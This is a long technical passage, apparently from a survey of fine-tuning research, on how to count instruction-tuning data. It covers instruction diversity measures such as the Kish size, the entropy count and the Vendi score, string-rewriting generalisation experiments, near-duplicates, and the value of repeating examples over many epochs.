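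A compromise is to count instruction tokens at partial weight. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave instruction and response tokens separate weights from 0 to 1. They trained 525 models, covering 35 combinations of weights for each of five base models and three training sets. The standard loss, which gives instruction tokens a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1, never had the highest average over five benchmarks in the 15 pairings of base model and training set. Giving both kinds of token a weight of 1 produced the highest average in one pairing.

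This is weaker evidence against the standard loss than it appears. If all 35 combinations were equally good, any given one would have about a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 cases. On individual benchmarks, the best combination gave instruction tokens no weight in 32 of 75 cases, although only 5 of the 35 combinations do so. Instruction tokens can still teach a model something, since models trained only to predict the instructions in a large, varied set improved on the base model in four of the five benchmarks. But Chatterjee and colleagues found no weights that were best for every model and dataset, so an instruction token can't be counted as a fixed number of response tokens.

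### Examples times average length

Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to combine the number of examples, N, with their average length in tokens, L. They call the product the dataset volume, V = N × L, and propose

accuracy = A × V^β × M^γ + E

where M is the size of the model and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. They argue that this captures how a dataset is composed, which a plain token count misses. But the number of examples times their average length is the total number of tokens, so the formula gives the same prediction for a few long examples as for many short ones.

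They fine-tuned models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters to detect gender bias, using three selections of about 11,550 tokens each. Mean accuracy was 27.8% with 171 long examples, 29.4% with 347 of medium length and 29.4% with 455 short ones. The volume law cannot represent this difference because it gives N and L the same exponent. A formula that could represent it would need a separate exponent for each.

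The experiment is too weak to estimate those exponents. One label in the data is four times as common as the other, so if the test set has the same split, always choosing the common label would score about 80%. The models apparently learned very little from any of the selections. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes more broadly that sets with equal numbers of tokens can differ in diversity, redundancy, quality and relevance to the task.

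### Rewriting strings

Measuring the effect of diversity alone requires changing the number of distinct instructions while keeping the number of examples fixed. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) did this in *Only-IF* with an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule x → y, telling the model to replace the first occurrence of x in a string with y. For the rule aa → bac and the string caaba, the correct output is cbacba. The task comes from Markov algorithms, which chain such rewrites and can carry out any computation, but the model had to make only one rewrite at a time.

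The model was a small GPT-2 with six layers, trained from scratch for 50 epochs. In the main experiments, the strings had 50 letters and the patterns in the rules had 20. The training set always contained one million examples, made by applying I rules to S strings each, so that

I × S = 1,000,000

The training set had 10,000 strings per rule when there were 100 rules, but only 10 per rule when there were 100,000. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training set.

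Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, however many strings they saw for each, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules always did. An earlier version of the work, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), puts the turning point at about 400 rules, although elsewhere it gives 500 as the minimum. The change is as sharp as in the grokking experiments, but here the total number of examples stays the same.

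The model began to generalise when it still had ample room to memorise every rule, so lack of storage does not explain why it generalised. A network of this shape has about 5 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 18 million bits. A pattern of 20 random letters carries 94 bits, so 400 rules with two patterns each come to about 75,000 bits, less than half a percent of that capacity.

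In a second task, some rules did not apply to the input string, and the correct output was then the unchanged string. With few rules in training, the models copied every input. With about 400, they learned to rewrite when the rule applied and copy when it did not. The share of inapplicable rules, which ranged from 10% to 50%, made little difference to how many rules the models needed.

Real instruction sets are uneven, with many examples of some tasks and few of others. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by dividing the million examples among the rules according to a power law. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became uneven enough, but unevenness did little harm with 10,000 or 100,000 rules.

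They suggest that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples has hardly any effect on the model, so an uneven set of 1,000 rules effectively contains fewer than 500. This cannot be the full explanation, because a model generalises well when 10,000 rules share the examples equally, even though each has only 0.01% of them. Uneven sets probably harm generalisation because the common rules dominate them, and a model can learn those rules separately with little increase in its average loss.

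### Restricted families of rules

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too similar. In another experiment, both patterns in every rule had to belong to one of three families: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc), or a block followed by its mirror image (abccbaabc). Each family has a number of repetitions, k, and a higher k leaves fewer possible patterns. The models trained on rules with high k, and the test used rules with low k or no restriction.

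The first version of *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) reported that models trained on a single family of rules had zero accuracy on the less restricted rules. They could still apply new rules with the same restriction, so they had not just memorised the training rules. Training on a mix of repeated letters and repeated blocks did not help. Models trained on all three families failed on unrestricted rules when the training set had 500 rules, but reached high accuracy when it had 5,000.

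A possible reason is that a model trained on one or two families can find a shortcut that works for them, such as treating a run of equal letters as a unit, while with three families the general copying procedure is the simplest solution. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to check this. Neither the number of rules nor the number of families was enough alone.

### Diversity in pre-trained models

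A pre-trained model can usually replace strings already, so the original test is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Llama 2 7B a harder version, which required it to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. Each training set had 40,000 examples. With few instructions, the model succeeded only on cases that needed no change, but with more it learned the full operation. At 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples hurt performance only when the cut was uneven.

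They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 50,000 algebra examples. Each example gave a general identity, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and an expression in which to apply it, such as one containing (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)². Accuracy on new identities rose as the 50,000 examples covered more distinct identities. Unlike the rewriting rules, the identities have different structures, so learning them is closer to learning different tasks.

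For programming, the benefit of variety was smaller and had a limit. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 64.2% of test problems after training on 20,000 code examples. Replacing 2,000 of these with general instructions from Alpaca raised the score to 67.2%, but replacing 5,000 gave 64.5%. A model trained on 75,000 code examples reached 66.4%, slightly below the best mixture of 20,000. However, the larger run trained all the weights and the smaller ones used adapters, which may also have affected the scores. Differences of two or three points could also come partly from chance.

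The clearest results come from Mistral 7B trained on general skills. UltraInteract contains mathematics, programming and logic problems, while OpenOrca covers a wider range of requests:

| Training set | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average of the other benchmarks | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 | 39.1 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 | 44.9 |

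Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. Their results support this for instruction following, which did not improve when the training set grew from 20,000 to 80,000 problems of the same kind but improved a lot with 20,000 mixed examples. On the other benchmarks, the 80,000 uniform examples did better than the 20,000 mixed ones. The number of distinct instructions may therefore be the best count for teaching a model to follow instructions, and the number of examples for teaching it skill.

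### More tasks or more examples per task

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, made the same comparison with real tasks. Their collection contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types, such as answering questions, rewriting text and classifying it. Each task has a written definition and a few worked examples. They fine-tuned T5 models on up to 757 tasks and tested them on 119 others of types absent from training. They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

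With the 3-billion-parameter T5, each doubling of the number of training tasks added about the same number of points, up to the full 757. Adding more than 64 examples per task did not help, so the gain from more tasks did not come merely from having more examples. At 64 per task, all 757 tasks would need about 48,000 examples, roughly 1% of the 5 million available.

Training on more varied tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A T5 model with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model, about four times as large, scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, about a sixth as many.

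Wang and colleagues' results agree with the string-rewriting results about what to count, but performance grew steadily, whereas the rewriting models jumped from failure to success at a threshold. One reason may be that the ROUGE-L score is an average over 119 tasks of very different difficulty, so separate jumps on each would blend into a smooth curve. Another possible reason is that T5 was pre-trained and already had some of the skills the tasks needed. The tasks in this collection also differ from each other far more than the rewriting rules do, so 757 tasks are not comparable in diversity to 757 rules.

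### Three effective numbers

In an uneven set, the number of distinct instructions gives an instruction with one example the same weight as one with 900. Statisticians and ecologists have developed measures that take the shares into account. If instruction i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples, three possible sizes are:

- The distinct count is the number of instructions with at least one example.
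- The Kish effective sample size, from survey statistics, is 1 / Σ pᵢ². The sum is the probability that two randomly drawn examples have the same instruction.
- The entropy count is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The entropy in the exponent measures how hard it is to guess which instruction a random example has.

All three equal I when I instructions have equal shares, so the main string-rewriting experiment cannot distinguish between them. They differ greatly for a set in which 900 examples have one instruction and another 100 have one each:

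| Measure | Calculation | Effective number of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | 1 + 100 | 101 |
| Kish size | 1 / (0.9² + 100 × 0.001²) = 1 / 0.8101 | about 1.2 |
| Entropy count | exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 100 × 0.001 ln 0.001) = exp(0.786) | about 2.2 |

The Kish size squares each instruction's share of the examples, so a dominant instruction almost completely determines it. If one instruction has 90% of the examples, the Kish size cannot exceed 1.24, even if the other 10% contains a million different instructions. The entropy count gives rare instructions more weight than the Kish size does.

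None of these measures recognises that two instructions may be almost the same. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, extends the entropy count to handle similarity. The user chooses a similarity function, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. For n examples, the similarities of all pairs form an n × n matrix K. With λ₁ to λₙ for the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1, the score is

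Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score uses eigenvalues in place of the shares. If two examples have similarity 1 when they share an instruction and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues equal the shares and the Vendi score equals the entropy count.

Friedman and Dieng also prove a rule for combining groups that have nothing in common. In the set above, the 900 identical examples have a score of 1 and the 100 single ones a score of 100. The entropy of a 90–10 split is 0.325, so the combined score is

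exp(0.325) × 1^0.9 × 100^0.1 = 1.384 × 1.585 ≈ 2.2

as before. If the 100 single instructions were really one instruction in different words, with similarity 1 to each other, the last factor would be 1 and the score would drop to 1.4.

There are many other measures of this kind. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the family of Hill numbers, which includes the distinct count, the entropy count and the Kish formula as orders 0, 1 and 2. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) compares measures that work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Most of the measures based on the distribution of the data can be read as effective numbers. All of these measures need a choice of how to measure similarity. Calculating the Vendi score directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, which is manageable for 1,000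 pairs.

### Which number fits the experiments

Only the uneven sets can show which measure predicts generalisation. With 1,000 rules, an uneven distribution lowered accuracy although the distinct count stayed the same. With 10,000 rules, an uneven distribution did not lower accuracy, although it greatly reduces the Kish size. A measure between the distinct count and the Kish size would fit these results better.

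The power law in the string-rewriting experiments allows a rough calculation. It has the density αx^(α−1) for x between 0 and 1, and the steep change for 1,000 rules came at a shape parameter α of about 0.2. Dividing the interval equally among the rules gives these sizes at that value:

| Distinct rules | Entropy count | Kish size | Effect of unevenness on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 170 | about 15 | Steep change |
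| 10,000 | about 1,300 | about 37 | Little |
| 100,000 | about 12,000 | about 94 | Little |

Models trained on the evenly distributed sets failed below 300 rules and succeeded above 1,000. The entropy count puts the first uneven set below this range and the other two above it, which matches the results. The Kish size would predict failure for all three, and the distinct count would predict that the first is as good as an even set of 1,000.

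The string-rewriting findings therefore favour the entropy count, which gives 2.2 for the set of 900 and 100. This support is tentative because *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* is inconsistent about whether accuracy fell above or below 0.2. If models with 10,000 rules also performed well with much more uneven sets, the distinct count would fit the findings better.

A larger version of the example would better test which count predicts generalisation. With 900,000 examples of one rule and one example each of 100,000 others, the distinct count is 100,001, the entropy count is about 4.4 and the Kish size is still 1.2. If a model trained on this set generalised, only the distinct count would have predicted it. The small version would not distinguish the three measures, since all of them are below 300.

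Pre-trained models may behave differently. When Shaham and colleagues replaced 40 of the 4,640 English pairs used to tune PaLM 2 with pairs in 11 other languages, its answers in those languages improved markedly. If we count languages instead of instructions, only the distinct count changed much, rising from 1 to 12, while the entropy count rose to 1.07 and the Kish size to 1.02. A few examples may have been enough because PaLM 2 had learned the languages in pre-training, whereas the small GPT-2 had to learn how to rewrite strings from the examples.

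### One instruction on varied inputs

A count of instructions, whether distinct or effective, ignores the inputs. A thousand translation examples with the same instruction count as 1 by any of these measures. But another of the string-rewriting experiments shows that varied inputs can help a model apply instructions it has not seen.

Zhang and colleagues varied how many times the pattern x appeared in the input string. The correct response was always to replace only the first occurrence. Some models trained on strings with a fixed number of occurrences and others on a mixture, and the test used new rules with anywhere from 1 to 20 occurrences:

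| Occurrences in training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

Models needed fewer rules when their inputs were mixed. Those trained on 500 rules and mixed strings did better than those trained on 1,000 rules and strings with a single occurrence. But models trained on 200 rules did poorly however varied their inputs were. So inputs and instructions both contribute, and neither can fully replace the other. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow data is consistent with this.

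One could include the inputs in the Vendi score by measuring similarity between whole examples. It would then be hard to decide how much a new input is worth compared with a new instruction. Wang and colleagues found saturation at 64 examples per task, which suggests that the value of another input falls quickly, but this figure is an average over many tasks.

### Paraphrases and near-duplicates

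Suppose a training set contains both "Summarise this article" and "Give me the main points of this article". These count as two distinct instructions by wording but one by meaning. The Vendi score can fall between 1 and 2, depending on the similarity function. For two examples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22.

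A paraphrase adds little if the model already treats both wordings alike, but tuned models often do not. Chatterjee and colleagues measured how sensitive their models were to misspelled, reworded or reformatted versions of 5,000 Alpaca instructions. Models trained with the standard loss were often more sensitive than the base model. Such models might still learn something from paraphrases, but the researchers did not test this by training on them.

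Near-duplicate instructions can also require opposite answers because of a single word. "Label favourable reviews as positive" and "Label favourable reviews as negative" would probably have very similar embeddings, so the pair's Vendi score, if based on embeddings of the instructions, would be little more than one. Yet the pair could do more to teach a model to read instructions closely than two instructions on unrelated subjects.

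A similarity function based on the model's own training would avoid some of these errors. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared gradients, as Je and Raffel did to predict how many examples a task needs. They took 1,000 web documents and altered each by dropping words, replacing characters, changing the capitalisation or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and the altered version, with unrelated documents as a baseline.

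In small models, gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation, and the gradients of some altered versions of a document were no closer to the original's than those of an unrelated document. In more capable models, the gradients of altered versions were clearly closer to the original's than those of unrelated documents. This similarity also grew during training. An English document and its French translation are therefore two different examples when training a small model, but closer to a repeat when training a larger one.

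Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula for the effective size. Suppose that n documents are random draws from K equally common meanings, and that ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two versions of the same meaning, after subtracting what all documents have in common. Then

effective size = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

For 1,000 examples drawn from paraphrases of 100 instructions, a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective size of about 500, and a ρ of 0.9 gives about 100. When some meanings are more common than others, K is replaced with 1/Σw², the Kish formula applied to meanings, where w is each meaning's share.

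The formula has not been tested directly on instruction data. The gradient comparisons used pre-training documents, and the training experiments used exact copies because models small enough to train repeatedly could not recognise translations as duplicates. The formula also measures only how far examples push the model in different directions, not whether those directions are useful, so random strings would have a large effective size.

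It does explain why a count of distinct instructions may not carry over from one model to another. A person who knows how to find and replace text would treat all the rewriting rules as one instruction with different inputs, and would need to see it only once. The small GPT-2 started without this general skill and needed about 400 rules to acquire it. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* notes that most pre-trained language models can replace strings accurately before any fine-tuning. For those models, the thousand rules that taught GPT-2 a general skill would be a thousand examples of a task they could already do.

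## Counting repeated passes over the same examples

Developers usually fine-tune for several epochs, so the model sees exact copies of each example, which are the extreme case of near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on 1,000 pairs. This would be worth 1,000 examples if repeats taught nothing, and 15,000 if they were as good as new examples. Formulas from pre-training place the value between these limits. But in fine-tuning on long worked solutions, repeating a few examples has given better results than the same amount of training on new ones.

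### The value of a repeated token in pre-training

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. The first few repeats were almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. With many more epochs, the gain from each pass shrank towards zero.

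Their formula assumes that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra epochs after the first, and δ the fraction lost each time, the effective data size is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

For small δ, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single epoch. The best fit to 182 runs was R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before it. Four epochs then count as 3.7 and 16 epochs as 10.6, and no number of epochs can count for more than 16.4. If the formula held for instruction tuning, 15 epochs over 1,000 pairs would be worth about 10,200 pairs.

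In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula. For each model size, they trained a series of models for one epoch on increasing amounts of fresh data, then found how much fresh data gave the same loss as a run with repeats. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs when the run used up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it used 300.

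The order of the repeats also mattered. When a model went through one part of the data several times before moving on to the next, its loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the same repeats were spread out. A formula that uses only the numbers of tokens and epochs cannot account for this difference.

A more basic weakness of the 2023 formula is that D′ never falls as epochs are added, so the predicted loss never rises. In practice it can. About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for overfitting:

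L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and E, A, B, P, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The last term, which is new, grows with extra epochs and with parameters per unique token, so large models overfit small datasets sooner.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the new formula on models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs. Among runs with repeats, it explained 95% of the variation in loss. The older formula explained 58%, even after they refitted R* to their own runs, which lowered it to 7.75. The new formula also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better. In one comparison, they used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The older formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters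 and 3 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller.

The penalty also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay ten times the usual strength cut P by about 70%. The worth of a repeated token therefore depends partly on how developers train the model, and a value of R* from one recipe can't be applied to another.

### 128 epochs on 400 examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested repetition directly by fine-tuning three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The training examples came from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and covered mathematics, programming, precise instructions and general conversation. Each response contained a long chain of reasoning written by another model, and they left out examples longer than 10,000 tokens.

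From this data they drew nine random sets, doubling in size from 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set contained in the next. The batch size was one, so the number of updates equaled the number of unique examples times the number of epochs. They trained on each set for between 1 and 256 epochs, up to a limit of 51,200 updates. Every run started from the base model and had its own learning-rate schedule. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem and 4 to each GPQA question, and averaged the accuracy.

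The table shows the runs that used the full budget. The second column applies the 2023 formula to examples instead of tokens, which makes little difference because random samples from one source have similar average lengths.

| Epochs × examples | Effective size by the 2023 formula | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
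| 1 × 51,200 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 2 × 25,600 | 50,400 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 78.8% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 47,700 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 42,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 33,900 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 22,900 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 64 × 800 | 12,900 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100.0% |
| 128 × 400 | 6,550 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

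All three models did worst after a single epoch on the largest set. Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples instead raised its score on every benchmark, by 12 to 26 percentage points.

The last column shows token accuracy, the stopping signal that Kopiczko and colleagues propose. It is how often the model's most probable next token was the correct one, measured on 200 training examples. Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on the size of the set. Benchmark accuracy stopped improving at about the point where token accuracy approached 100%, so a developer can add epochs until then. For Qwen3-4B, the best result came slightly earlier, at 96%.

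Either too much repetition or too little variety could have caused Qwen3-4B's later decline, because with a fixed budget, every doubling of the epochs halves the number of examples.

In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues varied the number of examples while keeping the number of epochs at 16. They trained Olmo3-7B on Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, and going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the solutions came from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase barely changed accuracy (20.6% and 20.8%). New examples therefore still helped if they were good, but a single pass over them was not enough to get the benefit.

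### Why the formula fails here

By the 2023 formula, 400 examples can never be worth more than about 6,550 fresh ones, however often they are repeated. That is roughly an eighth of 51,200, yet Olmo3-7B was more than twice as accurate after repeated training on the 400 examples as after a single epoch on 51,200. Changing R* would not fix this, because D′ can never exceed U(1 + R), the total amount of data processed. At equal budgets, the formula therefore always ranks a single epoch on fresh data first.

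The 2026 revision does even worse outside the range it was fitted to. The 400 examples contain at most 4 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 127 extra epochs, Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty comes to more than 5,000 nats per token, while a model that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. They caution that their law may not extend to larger models or more epochs. The ratio N/U is also a problem, because it is meant to compare the model's size with all the data it has learned from, but for a fine-tuned model U leaves out trillions of tokens of pre-training.

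Estimating how much fresh data would match the repeated passes, as Chai and Xiong do, gives an equally strange answer. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, one epoch on 6,400 examples gave 10.6% accuracy and one epoch on 25,600 gave 13.3%. If every further fourfold increase added the same 2.7 points, matching 16 epochs on 400 examples would take about 18 million fresh ones. The figure is so large because a single epoch uses the data so poorly, not because the 400 examples contain that much information.

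**Unfinished answers** account for much of the difference. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 epochs on 1,600. An unfinished answer counts as wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues break this down for GPQA:

| Epochs × examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
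|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, which suggests that repetition mainly taught the model to finish its answers. But this comparison may understate how much repetition helped, because the one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, while the 16-epoch model finished nearly all the questions and was right about as often.

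Both runs contained 51,200 responses with an end, counting repeats, so the one-epoch model did not lack examples of stopping. A likelier reason is that errors build up over a long answer. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off track for good at each token, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without doing so. If the risk is ten times smaller, the chance is 90%. Repetition made the models' predictions more concentrated, which would reduce the risk of sampling a bad token. Lowering the one-epoch model's sampling temperature, or making it give an answer shortly before the limit, would show how much of the gap comes from this build-up of errors.

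The learning rate is a less promising explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues tested several values on the one-epoch run with 51,200 examples and used the best one for every run. This favours the one-epoch run, which still did worse than the repeated runs. The repeated runs might have done even better with their own learning rates.

The one-epoch model may simply have had too little training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base and long solutions to mathematics problems, and added a run that repeated the larger set as well. All three runs had 640 updates:

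| Training | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch on 20,000 examples | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 8 epochs on 2,500 examples | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 8 epochs on 20,000 examples | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Eight epochs on the small set beat one epoch on the large set on eight of nine benchmarks. Eight epochs on the large set did best on seven, but that run processed eight times as many examples in total. Kopiczko and colleagues' limit of 51,200 updates ruled out such a run, so their result is about how to use a fixed amount of training. It does not show that a developer with 51,200 good examples should discard most of them.

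Under-training does not explain why repeats train a model faster than new examples do. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found the same effect in small networks on artificial tasks. In one task, each input is a list of 20 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the network has to learn that the answer is the product of the numbers in six fixed positions. The network learned the rule in 1,500 steps when trained on 16,384 inputs, but needed more than 2,000 when trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs. Since every step used the whole training set, training on the smaller set took about 99% less computation.

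Liu and colleagues trace this to chance imbalances in small samples, which make the network's second layer grow faster and so speed up learning in the first. Training on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit did not come from the information in the labels. Adjusting the layers' starting weights or learning rates removed most of the difference. The networks were mostly two-layer ones trained from scratch. If the same mechanism operates in a language model, separate learning rates for different layers should narrow the gap between one epoch and many.

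### Fresh examples before repeats

The formulas may have been right about loss, which is what they predict. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, loss on held-out examples rose substantially with more epochs, while benchmark accuracy improved.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar split on four datasets from business customers but drew the opposite practical conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, then rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Even so, a language model grading the answers rated the eight-epoch versions at least as good as those trained for fewer epochs.

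The paper then compared new examples with repeats, keeping the total number of examples processed equal. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 unique examples lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 6% on average. The paper recommends using new examples before repeating any, and staying near two epochs.

This advice conflicts with Kopiczko and colleagues' result less directly than it seems to. New examples had the advantage in loss, which in the same study was a poor guide to how many epochs gave the best answers. For the larger datasets, O'Neill and colleagues graded only 50 answers per model, too few to settle whether new examples also improved the answers more than repeats did. They also left training on reasoning traces to future work. Repetition has less to fix on tasks where the model finishes its answers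 after one epoch.

Their stronger argument for few epochs is that extra epochs damage other abilities. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The score fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. Using adapters did not prevent the damage. For a developer whose instructions may change later, the harm from extra epochs could outweigh the gain on the task.

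Kopiczko and colleagues, however, report that repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than one pass over a larger set. They measured forgetting on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed answers. A model can score well on such a test without following instructions well, so both findings may hold. The starting point matters too. O'Neill and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models began with an IFEval score of 0.78, which left a lot of room to fall. Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter base model began at 0.64 and reached 0.69 after eight epochs.

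Part of the damage may come from the learning rate. When O'Neill and colleagues reran one eight-epoch run without lowering the learning rate towards the end, the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39, although validation loss was about the same. A constant learning rate can even look helpful when judged by validation loss. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in pre-training, it allowed the most repeats before validation loss began to rise.

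More unique data lowers the best loss a model can reach with any number of epochs. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned search models based on BERT, an older and smaller type of language model. They trained each model until its loss on test data began to rise, so more epochs would not have lowered it further. For one model size, the lowest loss fell from 1.11 with 5,000 examples to 0.46 with 320,000. The learning rate affected how quickly a model reached its lowest loss, but changed that loss by only about 0.02.

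### Whether memorising and generalising compete

In Anthropic's toy model, repeated inputs replaced general features because the network had room for only a few directions. A language model has room for both. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 400 examples would fill at most about 0.3% of Olmo3-7B's capacity, so the model could learn almost every next token in them and still improve on new problems.

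Kopiczko and colleagues divided Qwen3-8B's solutions into those with correct and incorrect final answers, and trained a model on each set. After 16 epochs, the model trained on incorrect solutions scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the incorrect solutions may come from harder problems. The examples seem to have shown the model how to lay out its work rather than given it a stock of correct answers, as with the sums with random numbers that Misra and colleagues used before reinforcement learning. Kopiczko and colleagues similarly suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had, but they regard the cause as an open problem.

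*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same combination in models trained on ordinary prose. The researchers fine-tuned language models on a small set of texts until the training loss was close to zero. This overfitting steeply raised the loss on other texts, which means the models became worse at predicting them. But when the models always chose the most probable next token, they wrote long passages with much less repetition than before, and human readers preferred the results.

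These findings complicate a common view of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Ren and colleagues trace this view to a 2025 study by Chu and others, which used artificial tasks and no long chains of reasoning. Later work reported the same for mathematics after short training. Ren and colleagues first reproduced this result. After one epoch on mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but had improved little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions.

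As training continued, scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. After eight epochs, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA. If training had stopped during the dip, the results would have suggested that SFT does not generalise.

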